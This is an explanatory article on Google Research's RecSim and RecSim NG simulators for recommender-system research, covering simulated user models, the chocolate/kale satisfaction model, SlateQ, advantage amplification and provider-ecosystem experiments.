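# RecSim and RecSim NG: Google's simulators for recommender-system research

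## Why recommenders need simulated users, and how RecSim runs one

RecSim and RecSim NG are open-source platforms from Google Research that simulate the users of a recommender. A recommender selects items, such as videos or articles, to show to a user, and the set of items it shows at one step is called a slate. Each simulated user has interests, a level of satisfaction and perhaps a limited amount of free time, and a researcher writes the rules by which these change as the user consumes what the recommender offers. RecSim came out in 2019 and RecSim NG in 2021. *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021) presents RecSim NG as a response to the gap between simulation and real applications.

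A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to choose a slate based on what it has observed. Traditional recommenders mostly follow myopic policies, which predict the user's immediate response and show the highest-scoring items without considering later effects. If sensational clips get plenty of clicks this week but leave the viewer fed up by next month, a myopic policy will keep showing the clips.

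Reinforcement learning is the usual method for planning further ahead. The Farama Foundation (2022), a non-profit that maintains software for the field, describes it as a loop in which a learner observes its environment, takes an action that changes the environment, and receives a reward and the next observation. Through trial and error, the learner finds a policy that yields high reward over many steps. For a recommender, the environment is the user and the action is the slate. The reward is often engagement, such as clicks or watch time.

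### What a log of past behaviour leaves out

Trial and error on real people is slow and expensive, and some of the errors are unpleasant for them. Most recommender research has instead relied on logs, which are static records of what an earlier recommender showed and how users responded. One example is MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings. But a log can't show how users would have responded to items the earlier recommender never showed, or how seeing those items would have changed the users.

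Inverse propensity scoring, a statistical correction, partly makes up for the missing responses. It weights each logged response by the probability that the new policy would have made that recommendation, divided by the probability that the old policy made it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a small simulation of the correction's effect. Ten items have rewards of 1 to 10, and the old policy showed item *i* with probability (11 − *i*)/55, so the worst item came up ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, a learner trained on that log ends up showing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. That product is highest for items 5 and 6, and is the same for items 1 and 10. With the correction, the learner finds item 10, which has the highest reward.

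It can do so only because the old policy showed item 10 once in every 55 tries. If the old policy had never shown the item, there would be no response to reweight. The method also becomes unreliable when the new policy is far from the old one, because a few records then carry enormous weights. Analysts cap the weights to keep the estimate stable, but the capping biases the result, as Rohde, Bonner and colleagues (2018) point out in *RecoGym*. Planning over many steps makes this worse, since the ratios multiply along a sequence. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to have made each of ten recommendations, the record of that sequence gets a weight of 1,024.

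Recommender logs are especially likely to lack the most informative records. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) observe in *RECSIM*, the paper that introduced the platform, that a system tuned for immediate engagement is unlikely to have produced the slates that a policy with long-term aims would choose.

Reweighting also cannot supply data that was never recorded. Mladenov and Hsu (2019) note in *RecSim*, Google's announcement of the platform, that many of the factors behind a user's choice are absent from the data, and that a change of policy can have cumulative effects on behaviour. Ie and colleagues cite two live experiments in support. In one, the quality and quantity of ads gradually altered how well ads worked over a period of months. In the other, more varied recommendations on YouTube produced a similarly slow and persistent change in engagement. A researcher cannot work out from a table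 of film ratings how a viewer's tastes would have changed with a different sequence of films.

*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for newer kinds of recommender, still argues for simulating users because live exploration is often infeasible and logs make it hard to measure robustness, fairness and safety.

### The parts of a RecSim environment

Eight researchers at Google Research, including Eugene Ie, Chih-wei Hsu, Martin Mladenov and Craig Boutilier, wrote RecSim. Their paper is dated September 2019, and the public announcement came that November. Mladenov and Hsu explain that they built it because recommender research had no general-purpose simulator, whereas simulation had long been a main way to develop reinforcement learning in robotics. Google Research (2019) distributes the code with the warning that it is "not an officially supported Google product".

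RecSim is a kit for writing simulations. The developer supplies an environment with three parts. A document model generates the items, which are called documents in RecSim whether they are videos or songs. A user model generates users and tracks each one's user state, the variables that describe that user at a given moment. A choice model gives the probability that the user picks each item on a slate, or picks none. The recommender, called the agent in RecSim's documentation, is outside the environment and interacts with it through the simulator.

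At the start of a session, the simulator draws a user from the distribution the developer specified. Each step then goes as follows.

1. The document model supplies a set of candidate items, either a fixed pool or a fresh sample. The simulator passes them to the recommender together with whatever features of the items and the user the developer has made observable.
2. The recommender applies its policy and returns a slate. It might, for example, score ten candidates and return the top three.
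3. The simulator passes the slate and the complete user state, including the parts hidden from the recommender, to the choice model, which draws a response at random from the probabilities it has computed.
4. The user model updates the user state by means of the transition model, the rule for how a user changes after consuming an item. Interest in the item's topic may rise or fall, satisfaction may move, and the time the user has left may shrink.
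5. The recommender receives the response and can use it to adjust its policy before the next slate.

The session ends when it reaches a set length or when the user state reaches an end point, such as an exhausted time budget. The simulator then draws another user.

RecSim's choice models include the multinomial logit, a standard tool in economics. It gives each option a score *v*, and the user chooses that option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *v*. Suppose three videos score 2, 1 and 0 for a particular user, and choosing nothing also scores 0. The user then picks the first video about 61% of the time, the second about 22%, the third about 8%, and nothing the remaining 8%. RecSim also provides a cascade model, in which the user considers the items on the slate in order, so an item's position affects its chance of being chosen.

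### The probability of a whole run

These steps define a probability for every possible trajectory, the record of states, slates and responses over a simulated run. Write *D* for the candidates, *A* for the slate, *c* for the user's choice, *z* for the user state and *o* for what the recommender observes about the user. *H* stands for the history of everything observable so far. Ie and colleagues give the probability of the visible part of a run as

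$$\sum_{z_0,\ldots,z_N} p(z_0)\,p(A_0)\,p(c_0\mid A_0,z_0)\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(D_t)\,p(A_t\mid D_t,H_{t-1})\,p(c_t\mid A_t,z_{t-1})\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},A_t,c_t)\,p(o_t\mid z_t)$$

The terms before the product set up the starting user and the opening slate. After that, each step contributes five factors.

- $p(D_t)$ is the probability that these candidates are available. Nothing about the user or the past appears in it, so the supply of items does not react to what people click on.
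- $p(A_t\mid D_t,H_{t-1})$ is the policy. The recommender can use the candidates and the entire observable history, but *z* is missing: it has to infer the user's state from behaviour.
- $p(c_t\mid A_t,z_{t-1})$ is the choice model. The state carries the earlier index because the user chooses before consuming anything.
- $p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},A_t,c_t)$ is the transition model. The slate appears here alongside the choice, which leaves a developer free to let items change a user who merely saw them.
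- $p(o_t\mid z_t)$ is the observation model, which determines how much of the new state reaches the recommender, and with how much noise.

The sum at the front covers every sequence of user states that could have produced the same visible record, since a bored user and a contented one may leave identical clicks. If we treat the accumulated history as a single variable, each variable depends only on named variables at the same step and the step before. This structure makes the model a dynamic Bayesian network.

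Only one of the five factors, the policy, belongs to the recommender. A researcher can therefore replace it, leave the other four unchanged, run the same population of users again and compare the results. A log cannot support this comparison. It is possible in simulation because someone specified the choice and transition models beforehand, and it can be no better than those models.

### What the developer hides and what the developer rewards

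RecSim lets the developer choose which variables are latent, meaning present in the simulation but hidden from the recommender. In the example environment in RecSim's *Developing an Agent* (2019), the recommender observes the topic and production quality of 15 candidate items but nothing about the user, whose liking for each topic is latent. A recommender that ranks items by predicted click rate will favour topics with high production quality, because those attract clicks from every type of user, and it will miss users with niche interests. To find them, it has to use some slates for experiments.

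Real users' behaviour is a noisy signal, even when researchers are trying to measure the right thing. Ie and colleagues give the example of a listener who turns off a recommended song, perhaps because they dislike it or perhaps because the doorbell rang.

The developer also writes the reward function, which in RecSim converts the user's responses into a number. In RecSim's tutorial *Developing an Environment* (2019), this function adds up the engagement with the items the user clicked. Under such a reward, a user's latent satisfaction affects the score only through later engagement. But the developer, unlike the operator of a real service, can look up the satisfaction variable at any moment and check whether a recommender that scores well has left its users better or worse off. The tutorial's users suit this check because their satisfaction falls if they consume too much "chocolate" and too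 little "kale".

Once the reward is defined, a wrapper turns the environment into an OpenAI Gym environment. Gym is a common interface between simulations and learning algorithms. According to the Farama Foundation, people had installed it more than 43 million times by October 2022. Algorithms interact with a Gym environment through two main commands. In RecSim, "reset" draws a new user, and "step" takes a slate and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag for whether the session is over. An algorithm written for video games can therefore connect to RecSim even if its author knows nothing about recommenders.

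The software has aged less well than the design. OpenAI stopped maintaining Gym in 2020, and the Farama Foundation has since replaced it with Gymnasium. The installation notes for Google Research's *RecSim* (2019) package still list TensorFlow 1.15, the final 1.x release of the machine-learning library, as a dependency.

RecSim can also save each session as a log, so researchers can study the static-data problem in simulation. They can log sessions from a crude recommender, train a new policy on those logs alone, and then test it on new simulated users to see how much relying on the logs hurt its recommendations. Ie and colleagues also describe training a recommender on data from one choice model and testing it on users who follow another, which gives some indication of how much a result depends on the developer's guess about how people choose. They used this kind of test for SlateQ, their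 method for learning to recommend whole slates.

### The contrast with RecoGym

A year before RecSim, Rohde and colleagues, most of them at the advertising company Criteo, released a similar simulator called RecoGym, which also uses the Gym interface. Its simulated users alternate between browsing a shop and visiting other websites, where the recommender shows them advertisements and earns a reward for each click. In the paper's example, a user looks at products 104, 52 and 71, leaves the shop, ignores an advertisement for product 42, then clicks on one for product 52 and returns to shopping.

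RecoGym is designed to study how well a user's browsing predicts which advertisements they will click. In its model, the click rate for an advertisement is an increasing function of the user's tendency to view that product unprompted, plus a noise term whose size the researcher sets. With no noise, browsing data alone are enough to rank the advertisements correctly. As the noise grows, the recommender has to learn more from clicks.

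RecoGym's users move between shopping and other sites, and Rohde and colleagues let the click rate fall as a user tires of seeing the same advertisement, so Ie and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast with RecSim when they write that RecoGym "does not allow user state transitions". The important difference is that a recommender in RecoGym can't change what a user is interested in, though it can discover those interests and wear out an advertisement through repetition. RecSim's transition model allows recommendations to change a user's interests, and a recommender that plans ahead may learn to exploit this.

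### What its authors do not claim

Ie and colleagues built RecSim to find out where existing algorithms break, using stylised users who each reflect some particular aspect of behaviour. They say that they did not set out to build a "perfect" simulator and do not expect anyone to deploy policies learned in it on live systems. Mladenov and Hsu, writing two months later, are slightly more optimistic and suggest that transfer from simulation to reality might work "in certain cases".

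In 2019, others were already training neural networks on real data to imitate customers realistically, and more recent simulators use language models to simulate users. *UserArena* (2026), which proposes a test for simulated shoppers, says the language-model versions behave more expressively and lists RecSim among the early systems whose users follow configurable rules. Such rules do have an advantage for studying how recommenders change people, because a researcher can trace a shift in a RecSim user's interests to the line of code that caused it.

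RecSim comes with several ready-made environments, but its developers advise against using them as benchmarks, except for research on the specific phenomena each one models. This is sound advice, because a high score shows that an algorithm copes with one developer's assumptions about, say, how quickly users get bored, and those assumptions may have little to do with the users of any actual service.

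The original design also simulates one user at a time and assumes that what happens to one user doesn't affect another's state. It therefore can't model friends who share videos, or a recommender that tries different slates on many users at once and pools the results. The authors called this "somewhat limiting" in a footnote. In December 2019 Google Research added classes for multi-user environments, but these were abstract, meaning templates that a developer still had to fill in. RecSim NG later made populations of interacting agents a central part of the design.

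## How RecSim's users change, and what recommenders learned from them

The simplest case study Ie and colleagues ran in RecSim has users whose interests are hidden and never change. The recommender shows one item at a time, with the goal of collecting clicks. When a user's interest in the topic counted for much more than the item's quality, random recommendations earned a click 14.97% of the time. A greedy recommender given the choice model and the average user's tastes earned one 17.56% of the time. UCB1, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried, reached 25.17% because it learned what each user liked. When quality counted about as much as topic, learning individual tastes helped very little, and UCB1 scored 9.76% to the greedy recommender's 9.59%.

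With users like these, the recommender only has to learn a fixed fact about each person. The problem is harder when recommendations change how a user will respond to the next slate. RecSim's other case studies cover this, first with changes in satisfaction and then with changes in interests.

### Chocolate and kale

Items in the satisfaction model lie on a scale from "chocolate" to "kale". Chocolate gets high engagement now but lowers it later, while kale does the opposite. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) used the model to study slow changes in users, with chocolate standing for "manipulative, provocative or distracting content". RecSim's developer tutorial builds a version of the model.

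An item's kaleness, *k*, runs from 0 for pure chocolate to 1 for pure kale. The user's hidden state is a running balance of what they have consumed, called net kale exposure and written *n* here. Each item changes the balance to *n′*, and satisfaction *s* depends on the balance:

$$n' = \beta n + 2\left(k-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \text{noise}, \qquad s = \sigma(\tau n) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau n}}$$

Pure kale adds 1 to the balance and pure chocolate subtracts 1. The forgetting factor *β*, between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of older items. The logistic function *σ* turns the balance into a satisfaction level between 0 and 1, and *τ* sets how sensitive the user's satisfaction is to the balance.

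Users choose from the slate by a multinomial logit in which an item scores 1 − *k*, so chocolate attracts more clicks. The time they then spend on the item is random, and its logarithm follows a bell curve. In the tutorial's code, the centre of that curve is satisfaction multiplied by a number that depends on *k*, so a dissatisfied user spends less time on everything. (The printed formula omits the multiplication, though the surrounding text describes the effect.)

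To illustrate the trap, suppose that *β* = 0.9 and *τ* = 0.5, that there is no noise, and that the user starts at *n* = 0, where satisfaction is 0.5. Suppose also that the centre of log engagement is 5 times satisfaction for chocolate and 4 times for kale. One chocolate item lowers satisfaction to 0.38, and one kale item raises it to 0.62. The median engagement times, in seconds, are then as follows.

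| Items shown | First item | Second item | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate, chocolate | 12.2 | 6.6 | 18.8 |
| Kale, kale | 7.4 | 12.1 | 19.4 |
| Chocolate, kale | 12.2 | 4.5 | 16.7 |
| Kale, chocolate | 7.4 | 22.5 | 29.9 |

At any fixed level of satisfaction, chocolate produces more engagement than kale, so a myopic policy always shows chocolate and gets the result in the top row. Showing two kale items does slightly better. The best plan by far is to show kale first and chocolate second, because the kale raises the user's satisfaction, which then increases engagement with the chocolate. If the reward is engagement, higher satisfaction helps the recommender only while there is watch time still to come.

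### A reversed sign

In one online copy of RecSim's tutorial, the equations match those above, but parts of the code reverse the meaning of *k*. The balance update subtracts 2(*k* − ½) instead of adding it, so an item labelled as kale lowers satisfaction. The engagement calculation gives that same item the average engagement for chocolate. But the choice score is still 1 − *k*. Perhaps someone wrote the code for a scale of "chocolateness" and later renamed the variable.

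Because the reversal is only partial, the items that harm users now attract the fewest clicks, which removes the conflict between what users click on and what is good for them. A complete reversal would have changed only the labels.

Suppose a recommender always offers one item with *k* = 0 and one with *k* = 1, and the user always picks one of them. In both versions the user picks the *k* = 0 item, which is chocolate according to the equations, about 73% of the time. With *β* and *τ* as before, the equations make the balance drift on average towards −4.6, where satisfaction is about 0.09. In the code, the same clicks push the balance towards +4.6, where satisfaction is about 0.91. A researcher who ran this code and trusted the text would conclude that users who follow their impulses end up satisfied. The equations published by Mladenov and colleagues have the correct signs, so the mistake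 in this copy is not evidence against their results.

### Why slow changes are hard to learn from

In the simplest version of their model, Mladenov and colleagues let the recommender show either chocolate or kale, one item at a time. Average engagement is 8*s* for chocolate and 2*s* for kale, with *β* = 0.9 and *τ* = 0.25. These settings imply that showing only chocolate eventually yields about 0.6 units of engagement per step, with user satisfaction at 0.08. Showing only kale yields about 1.8, with satisfaction at 0.92. Showing two kale items for every chocolate item yields about 2.9, with satisfaction around 0.7. Maximising long-run engagement in this model therefore does not maximise satisfaction, but it leaves users far more satisfied than the myopic policy of showing only chocolate.

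Such a mix is hard to learn. The standard method, Q-learning, estimates a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the total reward expected from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards shrunk at each step by a discount factor *γ*. The gap between the highest Q-value and the second highest is called the advantage. If errors in the estimates are larger than the advantage, the learner may choose the wrong action.

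Advantages are small here because a single recommendation barely changes the user's satisfaction. Starting from a neutral user, one kale item raises it from 0.50 to 0.56. Mladenov and colleagues gave the recommender only a noisy reading of satisfaction, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times that change. When they ran Q-learning ten times, the estimated values of chocolate and kale were practically indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels, and the resulting policies were extremely poor. If satisfaction were fully visible, the right policy would be to show kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate once it passes a threshold.

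More data would not solve this, because the error comes from the recommender's imperfect view of the user. The problem is worse in real services, where Mladenov and colleagues estimate that a policy can influence users over a horizon of up to 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

Advantage amplification addresses this problem by making the recommender repeat each choice of chocolate or kale for *m* steps before choosing again. If the right choice stays right throughout, repeating it loses no value, while each repeat of the wrong choice loses more. With *m* = 5 and a discount factor of *γ* = 0.99, the difference in value between the two choices grows almost fivefold, provided that the user changes slowly enough.

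Commitment makes the recommender slower to react when the user does change. Mladenov and colleagues prove that it loses at most 2*mL*/(1 − *γ*) in total value, where *L* is the most an action's Q-value can change in one step. With the settings above, this bound is 1,000*L*, so it is reassuring only when *L* is tiny. A more flexible alternative subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the recommender switches to another kind of item. The recommender then switches only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, and it can still respond to a sudden event.

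To test both ideas, they trained ten policies for each setting on 30,000 steps of experience and measured each policy over 100 runs of 1,000 steps. Repeating actions nearly doubled performance at *γ* = 0.99, while switching penalties gave smaller gains. Mladenov and colleagues suspect that repetition also helps by changing the training data, which then includes users' responses after a sustained run of one kind of item. A second experiment, with items anywhere on the scale from chocolate to kale, produced a comparable improvement. According to Ie and colleagues, repetition brought the learned policies almost to the level reached when satisfaction is fully visible.

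These results come from a toy user with one hidden variable, but they show how a recommender designed to plan ahead can still go wrong. It may keep recommending chocolate because the benefit of kale is too faint for it to detect.

### Users whose interests move

In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) built an environment in which users' interests also change. Each item, such as a video, belongs to one of 20 topics. Fourteen topics are poor, with average quality between −3 and 0, and six are good, with averages between 0 and 3. Every user has an interest between −1 and 1 in each topic, and for simplicity the recommender can see these interests. Users see a video's topic before choosing but discover its quality only by watching, so they choose based on interest alone, and their satisfaction afterwards depends only on quality.

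Quality affects the reward through a time budget. A session starts with 200 units, and each video uses 4 units minus a bonus proportional to its quality. By the paper's formula, a video of quality 3 uses about 0.8 units and one of quality −3 uses about 7.2. Better videos therefore make the session last longer, which increases engagement.

After a video, the user's interest *I* in its topic moves by 0.3 × |*I*| × (1 − |*I*|). It moves up with probability (1 + *I*)/2 and down otherwise. A user with an interest of 0.5 rises to 0.575 three times out of four and falls to 0.425 the rest of the time. A user at −0.5 who watches a video on the topic will probably like the topic even less. (The printed formula carries a minus sign that would make positive interests tend to fade, but the text makes clear that it describes the size of the change.)

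Ie and colleagues wanted neutral interests to change more than entrenched ones, but under this rule an interest of exactly 0 never changes. The recommender can strengthen a user's existing taste for a good topic but cannot easily create one.

### How SlateQ values a slate

Ordinary Q-learning needs a value for every action, and here each action is a whole slate. Choosing three different topics out of 20 gives 1,140 combinations. With 300 candidate videos, there are more than four million possible slates of three.

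SlateQ, the method that Ie and colleagues tested in this environment, relies on two assumptions about users. The first is that a user consumes at most one item from a slate. The second is that the reward and the change in the user's state depend only on the item consumed, whatever else was on the slate. The value of slate *A* for a user in state *s* is then

$$Q(s,A)=\sum_{i\in A}P(i\mid s,A)\,\bar{Q}(s,i)$$

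Here *P* is the choice model, and $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ is the long-term value of the user consuming item *i*. "No choice" counts as one of the items. The recommender learns one value per item and computes the value of any slate as the average of its items' values, weighted by how likely the user is to pick each one. When a user consumes item *i*, yields reward *r* and moves to state *s′*, the algorithm shifts its estimate of $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ towards *r* plus the discounted value of the next slate, which it computes with the same formula.

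RecSim allows a slate to change a user who only sees it, but SlateQ's second assumption rules this out. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that a thumbnail may arouse curiosity even if the user doesn't watch the video, but they consider the assumption a reasonable simplification when watching a video affects users much more than seeing its thumbnail.

Choosing the slate is still not trivial, because items compete for the same click. In an example from Ie and colleagues, "no choice" has a choice weight of 1 and a value of 0. Item *a* has weight 2 and value 0.8, while items *b* and *c* each have weight 1 and value 1. Ranking items by weight times value puts *a* first. But the slate of *a* and *b* is worth (1.6 + 1)/4 = 0.65, while the slate of *b* and *c* is worth 2/3. Including *a* lowers the total because it draws clicks away from items with more long-term value. Under the multinomial logit, a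 linear program finds the best slate exactly in a reasonable time. Ranking is faster but can, in principle, do arbitrarily badly.

### What SlateQ gained

Ie and colleagues tested each method on 5,000 simulated users, with slates of three items chosen from ten candidates. Some versions of SlateQ used Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best possible policy. Others used SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy that produced the data and then improves that policy by one step. In a separate test, users followed a cascade model with declining attention, while SlateQ still used the original choice model.

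| Recommender | Engagement, correct choice model | Average quality | Engagement, wrong choice model | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.59 | 159.9 | −0.60 |
| Myopic, simple ranking | 166.3 | −0.54 | 163.6 | −0.51 |
| SARSA, simple ranking | 168.4 | −0.49 | 166.8 | −0.42 |
| Q-learning, simple ranking | 168.4 | −0.49 | 166.5 | −0.42 |
| Q-learning, exact slates | 174.6 | −0.31 | 167.6 | −0.39 |

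With the correct choice model, the best version of SlateQ got 5% more engagement than the myopic recommender, and its gain over random slates was more than twice as large. The difference came from recommending better videos, which made users' time budgets last longer.

The tables in the paper report engagement and quality but not how users' interests changed. They therefore don't show how much of the gain came from changing those interests and how much came from picking better videos for the interests users already had. The difference matters for judging whether such a recommender manipulates its users.

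Under the wrong choice model, the lead over the myopic recommender shrank to 2.4%. SARSA also slightly outperformed Q-learning when both used simple ranking. Ie and colleagues attribute this to Q-learning training with the wrong model, whereas SARSA uses it only to compute averages and build slates. The test was fairly mild, because an examined video's chance of being picked still came from the probabilities SlateQ assumed, and the rules for how users change stayed the same.

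In another comparison, learning values for individual items beat learning values for whole slates. SARSA, which learned item values, scored 170.7, while full-slate Q-learning scored 164.2 and took about six times as long to train. The full-slate method found slightly better videos but failed to balance quality against what users were willing to click on.

Ie and colleagues then tested the SARSA version on YouTube's homepage for three weeks, with a small fraction of users. They used the same algorithm as in the simulation but trained a new policy on YouTube's own data. Engagement time rose significantly compared with a production system that optimised for immediate engagement. This is good evidence that the method works at scale, but it does not show that real users' interests evolve as the simulated ones do. The paper also reports no measure of whether users were more satisfied.

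### Later work in these environments

These results date from 2019, but the environments have remained in use as test beds. For example, Ray's *recsim wrapper* connects the interest-evolution environment to RLlib, an open-source library of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Pantea's *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared SlateQ with full-slate Q-learning in a new RecSim environment. Pantea varied how often and how far users' interests shifted. With fixed interests, SlateQ produced 463 units of engagement per session and full-slate Q-learning produced 425. With frequent, large shifts, they produced 480 and 424.

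But the average quality of the recommended items stayed close to 0.67 for all the trained recommenders, barely above that of random slates. Pantea attributes this partly to a discount factor of 0.5, under which a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one. Engagement in this environment also depended heavily on how well an item matched the user's current interests. The thesis therefore supports SlateQ's shortcut for handling slates but adds little evidence that recommenders can learn to plan ahead.

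Other researchers have built new simulators to cover behaviour that the early ones left out. In *KuaiSim*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier simulators don't provide several kinds of feedback at once, or signals that users are leaving or coming back. Without return visits, long-term harm is harder to study. RecSim draws a new user for each session, so it can't simulate someone staying away for a month after too much chocolate.

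Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) observe in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* that recent attempts to make recommendations more varied still mostly use static or one-shot settings and neglect how users' interests change.

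## RecSim NG: many agents and user models learned from data

RecSim simulates one user at a time, and the supply of items does not react to what that user clicks on. On a real service, the people who make the items react to how users respond. A video maker who gets few views may stop posting, which leaves the viewers who liked those videos with less to watch. RecSim NG, short for "next generation", puts any number of users and content providers in one simulation and lets each side react to the other. It also lets a researcher estimate the hidden traits of simulated users from recorded behaviour instead of setting every value by hand.

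Ten researchers at Google Research, five of whom had worked on RecSim, built RecSim NG. *Demonstrating Principled Uncertainty Modeling for Recommender Ecosystems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version, which they presented in September 2020. The full white paper, *RecSim NG* (2021), followed in March.

### Entities, behaviours and stories

A RecSim NG simulation is a dynamic Bayesian network. Write $x_t^i$ for variable *i* at step *t*, such as one user's choice, and $\mathrm{pa}(x_t^i)$ for the variables it depends on. The probability of a whole run is then

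$$p(x_0,\ldots,x_T)=p(x_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_i p\left(x_t^i\mid \mathrm{pa}(x_t^i)\right)$$

With thousands of users and dozens of providers, this network would be tedious to write out by hand, so the developer assembles it from entities, behaviours and stories.

An entity is usually a whole population, such as 2,000 users. A template defines the population once, so its members share the same rules but each has their own state. A behaviour is something an entity does, such as choosing from a slate or updating its interests. A story sets the order of events and passes the result of one behaviour to the next. In one story, for example, providers offer items, the recommender picks a slate for each user, the users choose, and their choices affect how much each provider offers next time. RecSim NG includes a library of ready-made behaviours, which Mladenov and Hsu compare to the layers that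 programmers stack to build a neural network.

One of the white paper's user models has interests that move. A user's interests *S* and an item's features *F* are points in the same space of topics. After the user consumes an item of quality *q*, the interests become

$$S' = S + \lambda q\,(F-S) + \text{noise}$$

where *λ* is the user's sensitivity. A good item (positive *q*) pulls the user's interests towards itself, and a bad one (negative *q*) pushes them away.

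Without the noise, each item multiplies the distance between the user and that item by 1 − *λq*. If *λq* is 0.1, ten good items at the same point close about 65% of the gap. The pull is strongest when the item is far from what the user currently likes, so a recommender can create a new taste in this model if it can get the user to consume unfamiliar items. In the SlateQ environment, by contrast, an exactly neutral interest never changes. Bad items push the user's interests away, each one harder than the last, and nothing in the formula limits how far those interests can move.

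### One program for simulating, fitting and training

RecSim can draw random users and simulate their behavior. RecSim NG can also compute how probable a finished run was under the model. It uses Edward2, a programming language that tracks the probability distribution behind each random draw, and TensorFlow, which computes gradients automatically. A gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the run more probable.

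Suppose a user has a single interest at 0 and consumes an item at 1 with quality 1, after which the interest is 0.3. The formula predicts a new interest of *λ*, plus noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the logarithm of the probability is −(0.3 − *λ*)²/(2*σ*²) plus a constant, and its gradient is (0.3 − *λ*)/*σ*². The gradient is positive at a guess of *λ* = 0.1, so the algorithm raises the guess until it reaches 0.3. With thousands of observations, the same procedure finds the value that best fits them all.

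Real logs record clicks and ratings but not users' interests, so the algorithm has to consider the many hidden histories that could have produced the same clicks. RecSim NG can do this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples hidden histories in proportion to how well they explain the data. Mladenov and Hsu describe this as running the simulation "in reverse". They suggest that a service could use it to infer how satisfied its users probably were, and so judge the quality of their experience.

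The same machinery can train a recommender. Let *τ* be a trajectory, *R* its total reward and *θ* the parameters of the policy. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, uses the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain *θ*. The algorithm simulates many users, then makes the slates from high-reward runs more likely and those from low-reward runs less likely. A researcher can therefore write the user model once and use it to generate data, estimate its hidden parameters and train a policy.

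### Recovering parameters that the researchers had set

The developers tested the fitting method on simulated users. They set each user's interests and sensitivity, ran the simulation, and gave the learning algorithm the record of the users' satisfaction but not the values that had produced it. The algorithm recovered those values from the record.

This test is useful because an algorithm that fails on data from its own model can't be expected to work on other data. But it provides very little evidence about people, because the data came from a model of the same form as those the algorithm searched. Real viewers' interests may not move in straight lines towards good videos. If they don't, the algorithm will still return the sensitivity that fits best, so finding a best fit doesn't show that the formula is right.

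Observing satisfaction also helped a lot. A real service mostly records clicks and watch time, and several different users could produce the same data. This happens in the formula for interests, where sensitivity and quality appear only as the product *λq*. The interests of a sensitive user shown mediocre items can therefore move as much as those of a less sensitive user shown excellent ones. A researcher who doesn't know the quality of the items can't tell these two users apart, however much data they have on how interests move.

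Mladenov and Hsu accept that a realistic simulator needs to be calibrated to observed data. But the developers write in the 2020 demonstration paper that they had mostly used RecSim NG, like RecSim, to study particular phenomena in a controlled way. The ability to learn from data made a realistic user model possible, but neither document shows that anyone had built one. Showing that would require comparing the model with real users.

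### Training a recommender that cannot see interests

In another experiment, the developers used REINFORCE to train a recommender for users whose interests it could not observe. The recommender worked from a record of each user's recent history, by default the last 15 items, and the developers varied its length. Each user's interests had 20 dimensions, and each slate had two items. Training ran on batches of 1,000 users for 100 steps at a time, and the developers repeated the training 20 times.

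The record's length matters because each choice reveals little. If a user always picks one of two items, each choice carries at most one bit of information, so 15 choices alone could not determine even whether each of the 20 interests is positive or negative. A longer record contains more evidence, but if interests drift, its older part describes what the user used to like, and the policy has to learn how much to discount it.

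### Providers who respond to attention

The white paper's provider experiment has 2,000 users and 80 content providers, who together offer 400 items each period. It runs for 300 periods, and the developers averaged the results over 40 runs.

Each provider has a point in topic space, and its items are scattered around that point. Each user has a fixed interest vector, which the recommender can observe. A user's utility from an item is their affinity for it plus random noise. Providers care about how many users have recently chosen their items, and they produce more when that number is high and less when it is low.

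A myopic recommender shows each user the available items that fit best. Providers who start with a large audience then produce more items, so one of their items is more likely to be the best fit for somebody and bring in still more engagement. The catalogue gradually fills up with mainstream items. Users with unusual interests find fewer and fewer items that match their tastes, and the recommender can't correct this because it can only choose from existing items.

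The alternative policy boosts the scores of providers with low engagement, up to a cap. (The white paper's wording gives the boost the wrong sign, but its stated effect is to help these providers.) With the cap at 1.2, average cumulative user utility rose 23%, from 130.77 to 161.34. Larger boosts lowered it. This makes sense, because a boost immediately gives some users items that suit them less well. A small boost redirects users who were nearly indifferent and keeps a provider productive, while a large one sends users to items they don't much like.

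The recommender can see everyone's interests, so it never has to identify the niche users. In practice that is often the hard part, and an error could mean boosting a provider for people who don't want its items. The 2020 demonstration used a related model in which interests were hidden. The developers again reported higher satisfaction with a policy that took providers into account, but gave no figures.

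Average utility also doesn't show who gained and who lost. The average would rise by about 31 whether every user gained 31 or a fifth of them lost 20 each and the rest gained about 43. Mainstream users are the most likely to lose, because they were already getting items that suited them and now see some that suit them less.

### Choosing which providers to keep

The boost was a deliberately simple rule meant to demonstrate the software. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) had already presented a more careful method for a similar problem. Its experiments used the original RecSim, which shows that the older platform could handle a population if a developer wrote the extra code.

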